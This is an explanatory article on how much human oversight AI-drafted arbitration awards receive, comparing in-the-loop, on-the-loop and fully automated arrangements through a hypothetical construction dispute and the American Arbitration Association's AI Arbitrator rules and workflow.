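# Human-in-the-loop and fully automated AI adjudication: where the line falls in arbitration and other dispute resolution

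## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "fully automated" mean for an arbitration?

AI adjudication is the use of artificial intelligence to decide legal disputes, or to prepare a decision that a human then issues. It is used in private arbitration, courts, consumer complaint schemes and online marketplaces, and the program's share of the work varies widely. Some programs only sort documents. Others write the whole decision, including the outcome and reasons, for a person to review and sign. A few services issue the program's decision without anyone checking it first.

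Human-in-the-loop means that no decision takes effect until a human acts on it. Human-on-the-loop means that the machine's decisions take effect unless a supervising human steps in. A fully automated decision is one that a machine makes and puts into effect without human involvement in that case; engineers and soldiers usually call this human-out-of-the-loop. These definitions don't settle what counts as acting on a decision or stepping in. The terms developed in work on aircraft, weapons and machine learning, and people in those fields wanted a human involved for different reasons.

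### Arbitration in outline

Arbitration is a private way to resolve disputes in which the parties agree to be bound by the decision of someone they or an institution appoint. It starts with an arbitration agreement, usually a clause in a contract signed long before the dispute. A builder and a client might agree that any dispute over the work will go to arbitration instead of court. The clause often names an institution, such as the American Arbitration Association or the International Chamber of Commerce, whose rules cover how to file a claim, how to appoint the arbitrator, and what happens if one side does not turn up. The institution administers the case, and the arbitrator, or in larger cases a panel of three, decides it. Arbitrators are often lawyers, but in most places they don't have to be, and engineers decide many construction disputes. Arbitrators must be impartial and give each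 side a fair chance to present its case.

The claimant sets out a claim, the respondent answers, and the two sides exchange documents and witness statements. The arbitrator then holds a hearing or, in many smaller cases, works from the documents alone. The arbitrator decides what happened, what the contract and the law require, and who owes what, and records this in an award, a binding decision that a court can enforce.

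Every arbitration has a seat, the place whose law governs the proceedings. The seat is a legal idea more than a geographical one, so a case with its seat in London may consist entirely of video calls between Lagos and São Paulo. The courts of the seat supervise the arbitration. They can appoint or remove an arbitrator if the agreed method fails, and as a rule only they can set the award aside (cancel it, also called vacating or annulling in some legal systems).

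If the loser will not pay, the winner asks a court to confirm or enforce the award, which gives it the force of a judgment. For awards made abroad, the New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 states have joined, requires courts to do this, with a few exceptions. The grounds for setting an award aside are also few. Roughly, they are that there was no valid agreement, a party had no fair chance to be heard, the tribunal or procedure was not what the parties had agreed on, the arbitrator exceeded the powers the parties gave, or the award offends public policy. A plain mistake about the facts is generally not a ground, and in most countries neither is a mistake about the law. A wrong award therefore tends to stand, so most of the protection against error has to come before the arbitrator issues it.

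### Where the terms come from

The "loop" in these terms was originally a control loop. For example, a sensor measures a temperature, a controller compares it with the target, a valve opens or closes, and the sensor measures again. A pilot who reads an instrument and moves the stick is part of such a loop. When the autopilot is on, the pilot watches from outside the loop.

The phrase then spread to other fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces its present usage to several traditions that have since merged. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm, and in weapons systems, to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses are also used for further training.

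The best-known scale for grading the human's share of a task comes from research on undersea robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) dealt with vehicles that a computer could run by itself for short stretches while a person watched from a distance and occasionally took over or gave it new instructions. It set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human decides what to do and the computer carries it out. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action, but at all three levels the human can ignore it. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action and gives the human enough notice to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in what it tells the operator afterwards: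 everything at level 7, only what the operator asks for at level 8, and only what its program selects at level 9. At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

The boundary between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6. An arbitrator at either level would have the same draft award and the same power to reject it. If the arbitrator does nothing, there is no award at level 5, but at level 6 the draft becomes the award as soon as the time for objecting runs out. The upper levels matter much less in a legal setting, because an award has to reach the parties regardless of what the arbitrator is told about it.

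Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing on industrial process control, started from the observation that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the irony she identified: the more such a system can do, the more its operators lose their skill and grasp of the situation, so they are least ready to intervene when they are most needed. The related tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias.

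Military writers adopted the vocabulary and centred it on the authority to act. In the late 2000s, US Air Force planners expected that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions, because computers would react far faster than any crew. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined three categories. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does so without any human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), a law article on the US Department of Defense, describes much the same general usage but notes that it simplifies the relation between people and automated processes.

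Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is in effect out of the loop. In support, it cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots but thought oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Its later report, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), describes autonomous weapons without referring to a loop, as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. That description depends on where the decision comes from, whether or not a supervisor is present.

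"In the loop" has its loosest meaning in machine learning, where the loop is the cycle in which a model produces output, people label or correct it, and developers retrain the model. In this sense, a retired arbitrator who marks up old awards to help train a program is in the loop even for cases that the program decides years later without the arbitrator seeing them. No party to those cases would say that a human had taken part in them. A provider that advertises a human in the loop may therefore mean either that people helped train the program or that a person takes part in deciding the dispute.

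### Approving a decision and shaping it

Definitions of human-in-the-loop differ on how much the human has to do. Some writers require only that a human approve each decision, while others expect the human to help make it.

Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), defines "in the loop" by human approval in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020). The AI provides only recommendations or input, and no decision goes ahead without an affirmative act by the human, such as a command to proceed. The framework's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition and then makes the final diagnosis. The system must also supply enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors it used and their weighting. The weapons definition, by contrast, requires only a "human command",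 which on its face is enough however little the operator knew. The PDPC framework is voluntary but still current, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, lists it among Singapore's guidelines.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex, uses a more demanding definition from Methnani and colleagues, under which the human has an integral role throughout the operation and influences every decision cycle. Kaya and Bogers consider that the Jobindex recruiters meet this definition. A recruiter there analyses the job advertisement, assesses the candidates that the program recommends, and then searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people the program did not suggest. An arbitrator working in the same way would read the submissions, check the program's findings against the evidence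 and look for anything it had missed.

In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) define human-in-the-loop as giving real-time feedback that guides or corrects the system's outputs. They put a person who has the final say in a fourth category, "in command". Their examples make it hard to see how the two would differ in practice. The researcher in command reviews an AI's safety predictions for a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations, while the researcher in the loop reviews an AI's choice of trial participants and confirms it or not.

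They take these categories from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an independent expert group. The guidelines define human-in-the-loop differently, as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and add that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. Because the definition requires only the ability to intervene, read literally it would cover a system whose decisions take effect by default, provided that someone could have stopped each of them. Both the Singapore framework and the weapons literature would call that on the loop. In the guidelines, on the loop means human intervention during the system's design and monitoring of its operation. An arbitral institution could satisfy that by helping to design a program and checking its results every quarter, with no human looking at any particular case before the award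 went out. Human-in-command means overseeing the system's activity as a whole and deciding when and how to use it, which may include the ability to override a decision.

Mitchell and colleagues define "in the loop" most permissively. The human must take an active part by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data, and any one of these seems to be enough.

Much of this disagreement is easier to follow if one asks which part of the work each writer is considering. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the single ten-level scale into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In an arbitration, the functions are roughly assembling the file, weighing the evidence and arguments,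 choosing the outcome, and issuing the award. Definitions based on human approval concern the last function, while those that require the human to shape the decision also cover the weighing and choosing. Suppose a program does everything up to the choice of outcome and only an arbitrator can issue the award. The human is in the loop under an approval definition, but under the other kind it depends on what the arbitrator did before signing. This makes it hard to classify an AI-drafted, human-signed decision, in which AI first produces the outcome and reasons, and a human must review and issue the decision before it binds.

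Each category therefore has a loose and a strict translation into arbitral procedure.

| Category | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A program drafts the award, and it binds the parties once the arbitrator approves it. | The arbitrator also works through the evidence and the issues, and influences the findings before settling on an outcome. |
| Human-on-the-loop | The program issues awards by itself while the institution monitors the results and can suspend the service. | Each draft goes to a named arbitrator and becomes the award after a fixed period unless the arbitrator stops it. |
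| Fully automated | The program issues the award and no human has any part in the case. | The same, and the label also covers cases where a supervisor exists but has no realistic chance to intervene. |

Speed, the usual reason for taking people out of the loop, is a weak reason in arbitration. The ride-hailing firm Grab, an example in the PDPC framework, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, too many for staff to review individually, whereas an arbitrator ordinarily has weeks to decide. The framework also suggests considering whether a harm is reversible and whether the person affected has any recourse. On both counts, an award calls for more human involvement than a trip allocation, because courts seldom reopen the merits.

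Timing is a further difficulty for on-the-loop supervision in arbitration. The operator of a machine can often interrupt it partway through a task, but an arbitrator's authority generally ends with the final award, apart from a short period for correcting slips such as arithmetical errors or deciding a claim the award left out. A supervisor who notices the next day that the program misread the contract can usually do nothing about it, and if the losing party goes to court, the court will probably decline to review that kind of mistake. To catch errors of substance in time, an on-the-loop arrangement has to include a pause for objection before the award is issued.

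## Where does a decision drafted by AI and signed by a human belong?

An AI-drafted, human-signed award is hard to classify because the program and the arbitrator do different parts of the work. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four functions, but one of them, analysis, covers everything from reading witness statements to interpreting the contract, so adjudication needs a finer division. Seven steps are enough for most purposes: taking in the claims, finding the facts, framing the issues, applying the law, choosing the outcome, writing the reasons and issuing the decision.

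Suppose a flooring contractor lays a warehouse floor and the owner refuses to pay the $80,000 invoice. The contractor starts an arbitration, and the owner counterclaims $20,000 for repairing cracks. The contract requires the owner to report defects in writing to the contractor's head office within 30 days of completion. On day 24, the owner emailed photographs of the cracks to the contractor's site manager. The manager replied that someone would come and look, but head office received nothing.

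The arbitrator first takes in the claims, working out what each side wants and which documents it relies on. The arbitrator then finds the facts about why the floor cracked, what the repair cost and who emailed whom. The next step is to frame the issues, which are the questions that decide the result. One obvious issue is whether an email to the site manager was valid notice. A less obvious one is whether the contractor, by answering without objecting, waived (gave up) its right to insist on notice to head office. The arbitrator applies the law to answer these questions. The contractor gets $80,000 if the counterclaim fails and $60,000 if it succeeds in full. The arbitrator then writes the reasons, signs the award and issues it.

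In practice, deciding and drafting overlap, and an arbitrator who starts writing may discover that the reasons do not support the outcome. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard considers drafting integral to the thinking behind a decision, so a program that writes the first draft of an award may already be making part of the tribunal's decision.

At each step one can ask who produces the content, who can change it, and what happens if the human does nothing.

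### One dispute under four arrangements

This example assumes that the program always treats the email as invalid notice and never raises waiver, so it mistakenly arrives at $80,000. It also assumes that any arbitrator who reads the manager's reply will recognize the waiver issue and award $60,000.

When a human decides with AI help, the arbitrator reads the file and uses the program to build a chronology, search the exhibits and look up cases on notice clauses. The arbitrator spots the waiver issue, settles on $60,000 and writes the award. But if the program's chronology leaves out the manager's reply and the arbitrator never opens the emails, the award will wrongly be $80,000. Addleshaw Goddard warns that arbitrators may come to rely on AI summaries without analysing the primary materials.

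When AI drafts and a human must sign, the program carries out the first six steps and produces a reasoned draft awarding $80,000. The arbitrator can change any of it. An arbitrator who opens the emails will add the missing issue and rewrite the award. But one who checks only that the draft is coherent and its citations match the file will probably sign, because the draft quotes the notice clause correctly, has the dates right, and contains nothing to show that an issue is missing.

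When AI decides and a human may intervene, the same draft goes to the same arbitrator and becomes the award after ten days unless the arbitrator objects. When AI decides alone, the $80,000 award goes out as soon as the program finishes.

| Step | Human decides with AI help | AI drafts, human must sign | AI decides, human may intervene | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in the claims | Arbitrator reads the file, with the program's summary | Program summarises; arbitrator can correct it | Same, for ten days | Program |
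| Finding the facts | Arbitrator, with the program's chronology | Program makes findings; arbitrator can change them | Same, for ten days | Program |
| Framing the issues | Arbitrator raises notice and waiver | Program raises notice only; arbitrator can add waiver | Same, for ten days | Program |
| Applying the law | Arbitrator, with the program's research | Program finds the notice invalid; arbitrator can disagree | Same, for ten days | Program |
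| Choosing the outcome | Arbitrator | Program proposes $80,000; arbitrator can change it | Same, for ten days | Program |
| Writing the reasons | Arbitrator | Program writes them; arbitrator can rewrite them | Same, for ten days | Program |
| Issuing the award | Arbitrator | Arbitrator | Program, unless the arbitrator objects | Program |
| Result if the arbitrator never acts | No award | No award | $80,000 | $80,000 |
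| Result if the arbitrator relies on the program's work | $80,000 if the chronology omits the reply | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000, with no arbitrator |
| Result if the arbitrator reads the emails | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | Does not arise |

An arbitrator who must sign and one who may intervene both review finished work for a reason to change it, as a human on the loop does. The signature requirement adds a human-in-the-loop safeguard, because no award goes out if the arbitrator falls ill or forgets the case. But the reasoning still comes from a program, as in full automation, since the program framed the issues and chose the figure before any human looked at them.

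An AI-drafted, human-signed decision therefore has two defaults. There is no award until the arbitrator signs, and signing adopts any of the program's text that the arbitrator hasn't changed. An arbitrator who signs every draft unchanged will issue the same awards as a program deciding alone.

Withholding a signature also favors the warehouse owner, who keeps the $80,000 for as long as the case lasts. An arbitrator who doubts the draft but has no time to resolve the doubt therefore harms the contractor by delaying. Someone eventually has to sign a decision, which puts pressure on the arbitrator to sign the draft that already exists.

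Rewriting a draft also takes more effort than signing it. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, which would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agrees with the draft signs it. A referee who disagrees has to revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation makes disagreeing more trouble than agreeing, though it may well improve the program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes among its conditions for effective oversight that overriding the machine should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure staff by throughput.

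### Does the signature settle it?

Many lawyers would say the classification is simple, because a human approves every case and is therefore in the loop. The American Arbitration Association, which offers an AI Arbitrator for some construction disputes, uses the term this way in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, on the grounds that AI never decides a case alone. Heep, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) agree in *A Human in the Loop*, a law-firm article about the same service. They write that the draft never becomes final by itself, and that the arbitrator has the full record and can make any necessary revisions.

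*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives this reading its firmest theoretical basis. It defines a human as in the loop if the process cannot generate a decision without that human's contribution, as with an approval requirement, which it calls a "gate". A human is on the loop if the process generates decisions by default and the human can prevent, modify or override them, as with a veto window, which it calls a "switch". Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind, although it is only one more step on the ten-level automation scale. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, even if it becomes routine.

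This test has the advantage that an institution can apply it from its records. It can easily show who signed an award, but has no comparably easy way to show how hard that person thought about it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical work, also looks for a recorded act by an identified, authorised person. It separates "assist", where the person produces the decision with AI advice, from "adjudicate", where the person accepts something that AI produced. The framework classes both as human judgement. It notes that "Human authority does not imply human correctness", and in both cases guarantees only that an authorised person released the result.

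*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies a bare sign-off differently. It models the program as an oracle machine, a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine can pause, ask an outside source (here, the human) a question and continue with the answer. A question is a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. Stopping the machine altogether does not count as an output.

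If the flooring arbitrator may only sign or refuse the draft, the only possible award is $80,000. The program makes no real query, and Chiodo and colleagues call this "trivial monitoring", a form of human-on-the-loop. If the arbitrator may also rewrite the draft, the award could be $80,000, $60,000 or any other figure the arbitrator might reach. The program then makes one real query, whose answer is the output, and they call this "endpoint action". If the program instead paused after framing the issues, prompted the arbitrator for any that were missing, and drafted the award from the answer, it would make more than one real query. They call this "involved interaction" and consider it the most promising for safety but also the most complex.

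Baum and Laux ask whether there would be an award without the human, while Chiodo and colleagues ask whether the human can change what the award says. Parties have good reason to care more about what the award says, since a refusal to sign leaves them with no decision. The two papers agree on schemes that let the arbitrator revise the draft, because both would then put the human in the loop. But if arbitrators have no time to make revisions, their role is in practice close to just signing or refusing.

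Chiodo and colleagues also explain why the timing of the question matters to a person even when it makes no mathematical difference. In principle, a designer could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single choice at the end from a list of every combination of answers. People can manage 20 questions, but the list would have 2²⁰ entries, or about a million. A draft award that rests on 20 findings presents the reviewer with one of those combinations, already chosen. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained*, the program sends its issue summaries and analyses to the arbitrator for review before it drafts the award. That would be involved interaction if the arbitrator's corrections shape the draft. Otherwise it is still endpoint action, although the arbitrator has more to read.

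A human signature is not enough to support Heep and colleagues' claim that the framework preserves human judgment "at every decisive stage". In the flooring case, the decisive stage was framing the issues, where $20,000 depended on a question the program omitted. A human reviewing the draft might not revisit that stage.

Supporters of the plain reading can reply that judges have long signed opinions their clerks drafted. The strength of the comparison depends on when the clerk writes the draft. A judge who hears the evidence and chooses the outcome before asking a clerk to write it up has delegated only the writing of reasons, and a program used that way would belong under AI help. The closer parallel to the AI-drafted decision at issue here is a clerk who proposes the result and the reasons before the judge has looked at the file.

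Pasquale thinks the comparison fails even then. He argues that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has some experience of, while generative AI merely predicts the next bit of text. This is the weaker of his arguments, because how a program produces text does not establish how good its legal analysis is. He also draws on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case in which a minister with a statutory duty to consider certain representations relied on a summary of them. The court held that the minister could have help finding out what the documents contained, but had to form his own view of them. Justice Kiefel wrote that otherwise the minister would be considering "someone else's view of them". The duty came from a particular statute and does not bind arbitrators, but the reasoning applies equally to a summary by a clerk and one by a program. Pasquale accepts that this reasoning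 has limits. In another case, where the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, he would require the minister to consider the core arguments personally but not to read every page.

### Two meanings of "hybrid"

Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*, another law firm's commentary on the American Arbitration Association's service, calls the service a "hybrid model" rather than a fully automated one because the award does not rely solely on the AI's decision. This is accurate, and it attributes more of the result to the program than the plain reading does. But "hybrid" also describes an arbitrator writing an award with the help of an AI chronology, so the term does not distinguish a program that prepared a list of dates from one that chose the winner.

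Baum and Laux use "hybrid" more narrowly, for cases where a person reasons with the machine's representations and could not have formed the same judgment without them, such as a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display. They call a case "complementary" when the person could in principle reach the same judgment independently, as when a judge weighs a computer-generated risk score alongside the rest of the case. This distinction is separate from whether the person is in or on the loop, so all four combinations can occur.

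By this test, an arbitrator with the whole file is probably in a complementary arrangement, since nothing prevents an independent judgment. But a draft award gives the arbitrator much more to rely on than a risk score gives a judge. The judge still has to find reasons for the sentence, while the draft supplies reasons and a list of issues that looks complete. Baum and Laux treat the distinction as a matter of degree, and an arbitrator who knows the case only from the draft is somewhat closer to the surgeon's position. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) similarly argues that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shifts their attention and confidence in ways that shape the judgment.

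*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) would split the cases by who is in control. It calls a system "human-in-the-loop" when the AI drives the decision and humans correct it, so an institution that advertised a human in the loop in this sense would be telling its users that the AI was in charge. It calls a system "AI-in-the-loop" when the human decides and the AI assists, which clearly covers an arbitrator using a research tool. An AI-drafted award fits the human-in-the-loop category in the way the work proceeds, but the arbitrator's final authority fits the AI-in-the-loop category.

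Natarajan and colleagues allow for such mixtures because they see the two kinds of system as nested. In medical diagnosis, a well-defined subtask such as checking for drug interactions may suit automation with human correction, while the diagnosis as a whole needs a human in control. An AI-drafted award could similarly be described as an automated drafting task inside a process that a human controls. But the automated task covers six of the seven steps in the flooring case, whereas it is only a small part of a medical diagnosis.

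### What the label leaves out

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the loop metaphor for such systems. They point out that a system that produces decisions lacks the return path of a real control loop. An award goes out to the parties and does not come back. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that presents a system in the best light without disclosing its drawbacks. A typical definition of "human in the loop" requires human input "at some level", which they consider practically meaningless. They would rather ask whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human's contribution, whether the machine acts unless someone halts it, what the human can see, and whether intervening has any real effect.

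Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, has a more exact term for the worst case, "quasi-automation", which he defines as including humans as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system. One of his examples is police officers who search air passengers based on a computer's risk estimate. The officers can in theory ignore the estimate, but Wagner thinks they are highly unlikely to. His evidence for this is thin and rests partly on conversations with people who know the field. An arbitrator also usually has far more time than an officer at a border, although a referee with five minutes for each ruling is closer to Wagner's case.

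Pasquale cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can be a sensible way to get decisions of adequate quality at a tolerable cost. If the drafts are very good, a thorough review of each one may cost more than it saves. But that is an argument for trusting the program, so an institution that accepts it has less reason to call the human the safeguard.

A vague label also doesn't prove that the human contributes nothing. Two arbitrators might each sign 100 drafts without changing one, the first after reading every file and agreeing with every result, the second without opening a file. Both would have an override rate (the share of machine-drafted outcomes that the reviewer changes) of zero, and their awards may be identical, but only the first would have stopped a draft like the one in the flooring case. Baum and Laux make this point about supervisors who watch a system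 and choose not to intervene. These supervisors leave the output unchanged, but they would have stopped a defective one.

But outsiders cannot tell these arbitrators apart. Samaha considered "thoughtfulness audits" but had reservations, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and verify. Outsiders may not even learn how often reviewers override the AI. Before the AI Arbitrator launched, Travers Smith noted that the association had not indicated that it would tell parties whether the human reviewer had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision.

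The usual labels also leave out the parties, who can sometimes correct the program's work. HSF Kramer's *The AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator* (2025) describes a process in which the parties validate the AI's understanding of their submissions before it drafts anything. In the flooring case, this would give the owner a chance to notice that the summary had left out the manager's reply. It would help less if the summary included the reply but the program missed its legal significance when framing the issues, because that happens after the parties' check.

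### One scale or several questions?

Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale puts an award drafted by AI and signed by a human at level 5, where the computer needs the human's approval. On this scale, falling between human and automated decision-making is a matter of degree. The human has more control than at level 6, where they can only veto, and less than at level 2, where they choose freely among options. These differences matter even when the draft and the reviewer stay the same, because replacing the required signature with a veto period lets the award take effect even if the arbitrator does nothing, and removing the veto takes away the last chance to correct it.

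The ordering fails when reviewers differ in how carefully they review. One arbitrator might sign AI drafts after ten minutes, while another has only a veto period but spends two days on each file and rewrites a third of the drafts. The first has more control over whether an award goes out, but the second has much more influence on what the awards contain. A single scale has to rank one above the other and loses information either way. Baum and Laux accept that, under their own categories, a well-run on-the-loop arrangement may provide better oversight than an in-the-loop one in which the human signs without real judgment.

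Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to one-dimensional scales because they imply that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both, particularly in complex and poorly understood tasks. On his chart, AI-drafted awards would always score high on automation, while human control could range from slight to extensive depending on how the arbitrator worked. His chart improves on a single scale, but its "human control" axis still combines power over an award's content with power over its release, and the flooring case shows how much the two can differ.

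An AI-drafted, human-signed decision is therefore better described by asking who produces it, who can change it and what puts it into effect than by placing it partway along a scale. The program produces the outcome and the reasons. The arbitrator can change both, but the effect of this power depends on the arbitrator's time, information and independence. The decision cannot take effect until the arbitrator signs it. The word "loop" adds little to this description, and readers cannot infer these details from the word alone.

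The answers can also vary within a single case. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its route by default, so the driver is in the loop for one task and on the loop for the other. An arbitrator might write the section on waiver personally, check the program's finding on repair costs against the invoices, and leave its calculation of interest untouched. The parties would receive one signed award and could not tell from it which parts the arbitrator had worked on.

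## How does the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator divide the work?

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI Arbitrator to users on 3 November 2025. At launch, the service handled only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without a hearing, according to the association's announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). In the association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, Bridget McCormack, then its chief executive, called the name "AI Arbitrator" shorthand for "a series of agents" that work at different points in the case.

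The parties' rights come from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which took effect on 18 February 2026 and are apparently still the latest version. The service launched under the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), which differ in what the parties consent to and when the program drafts the award. The flooring dispute, with its $80,000 invoice and $20,000 counterclaim, is roughly the kind of case the service is meant for.

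### Filing and consent

The contractor files on the association's online platform with a short account of the dispute, the amount it wants and a copy of the arbitration agreement. It pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. The owner has ten business days to agree to the AI process and respond. If it brings a counterclaim, it also pays $2,500. An ordinary contract clause naming the association does not count as agreement to the AI process. If the owner refuses, the contractor gets a refund, and the case moves to the association's traditional procedure if the contract has such a clause.

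The November rules were less clear about an owner who never replied. The platform set the timetable once the respondent had filed a response "or the response deadline passes", so, read literally, the rules could have put an owner who stayed silent into the AI process. The February rules start the timetable only after the respondent has agreed, and they require the claimant to record its agreement too. This change made the rules match the association's public assurance that both sides must opt in.

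The need for consent has also slowed the service. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the tool had not produced its first award as of March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it, either in advance or once they are in dispute. Agreement is hard to get after a dispute has begun, because a party like the warehouse owner, who is holding on to $80,000, has little reason to choose a faster procedure.

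If the owner agrees, the contractor has ten business days to file its arguments, exhibits and legal authorities. The owner then has ten to answer, and the contractor has ten to reply. Since January 2026, an owner with a counterclaim has had a further ten business days to reply, according to the American Arbitration Association's monthly update *AI Arbitrator* (2026). Including the initial response period, these deadlines total 50 business days, or about ten weeks, before any extensions.

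Under Rule R-6, the program and the human arbitrator may consider only the position, argument and evidence in these submissions. A document that a party uploaded at filing counts only if the party selects it again. An owner who attached the site manager's reply to its first response but forgot to include it in the later submission would lose its best piece of evidence.

The same rule also causes a problem with waiver. Suppose the owner submits the manager's reply but never argues that the contractor gave up its right to notice at head office. It isn't clear whether the arbitrator may raise that argument. Arbitrators are generally wary of deciding a case on a ground that neither side has argued, and here there is no hearing at which to raise it. The arbitrator could perhaps invite written comments, since the arbitrator or the association may deal with situations the rules don't address, but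 the timetable leaves little time for that.

### What the parties see

The parties check the program's work twice, according to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's main page for the service. The program first summarises each side's claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or edit the result. It then produces a summary of the whole case, with the positions, key issues and a timeline, and the parties can add comments for the arbitrator to read.

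The second check gives the parties more than the law firms' 2025 descriptions suggested. If the key issues include notice but not waiver, the owner can point out the omission before the arbitrator begins. However, Rule R-6 guarantees the parties a chance to comment only on summaries of their claims, evidence, exhibits and legal authority. Whether they see the key issues depends on how the association runs the platform, and it could stop showing them without changing the rules.

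The February rules also moved the program's draft award to after the feedback stage. In the November version, the program prepared its draft once the submission period ended, so it could have written an award before the parties had corrected its summaries. Neither version requires the program or the arbitrator to respond to the parties' comments.

The launch announcement called the parties "the first level of human oversight". They are well placed to do part of that job, since the owner knows which emails matter and has $20,000 at stake. But the contractor has no incentive to report a mistake in its own favour. If one side drops out, the case continues and the platform flags the gaps for the arbitrator, but only one party will have read the summaries.

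The parties receive the final award but never see the program's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. In the flooring case, the owner might see a summary that lists the validity of the notice as an issue, but not the program's reasons for finding the notice invalid.

One reason to keep the draft private is that a party who had seen a draft in its favour would object to every change. Parties to an ordinary arbitration don't see the arbitrator's drafts either. Quinn Emanuel considers the process perhaps more transparent than a typical arbitration at the association, because the parties can comment on a case summary. That is fair as far as the summary goes, but in an ordinary case the arbitrator, or an assistant the arbitrator supervises, writes the hidden draft. Here a program writes it, and the parties cannot measure how much the program influences the result.

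The parties would also struggle to measure it afterwards. Under Rule R-12, they agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in any lawsuit about the arbitration. Rule R-11 lets a party request case documents, but the association decides which of them are privileged or confidential.

### What the arbitrator does

Under Rule R-7, the AI Arbitrator selects one human arbitrator from the association's national roster "to hear and decide the case". Parties or institutions normally make this choice. The program therefore picks the person who reviews its draft, and the rules give no criteria for the selection. This is convenient if the program only matches expertise and availability, but it would be a serious defect if the program came to favour arbitrators who rarely changed its drafts. Nothing suggests that this happens, though published criteria would let the parties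 rule it out.

Once selected, the arbitrator must disclose anything that might raise doubts about their impartiality. The association can disqualify an arbitrator for bias or for failing to act diligently and in good faith. If a party objects on the same grounds, the rules provide for the arbitrator's removal, apparently without anyone deciding whether the objection was justified. The program then chooses the replacement.

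The arbitrator works in a part of the platform called the Award Builder, which the parties cannot open. The program summarises the key issues, and the arbitrator reviews and edits the summaries. The program then analyses each issue. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of 9 July 2026, the arbitrator must give feedback on this analysis before going on to the amounts. The notes also mention an "edit-and-regenerate" option on the screen where the arbitrator reviews the analysis.

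These details suggest that the arbitrator can do more than review a finished product. The program uses the issue analysis to work out the award, so an arbitrator who adds waiver at this point should get a draft that takes it into account, without having to take apart a completed $80,000 award. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, this looks like involved interaction, at least for an arbitrator who makes real use of the feedback step. The notes set no minimum for feedback, and a brief note of agreement may be enough.

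The notes also show that the software did not always enforce the required step. Before the July release, arbitrators could reach the amounts without completing the feedback, and the program could use an unfinished issue analysis in the award. In some cases the platform still produced no issue analysis, and in others it wrongly indicated that the claimant had filed no position statement. The association asked users who encountered these faults to contact it so that it could confirm that the arbitrator had all the relevant information.

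Arbitrators can also ask an AI assistant questions about the documents. The assistant used to give the same answer for different documents, but this fault has been fixed. An arbitrator who asks the assistant what the emails contain, instead of opening them, is checking one of the platform's outputs against another.

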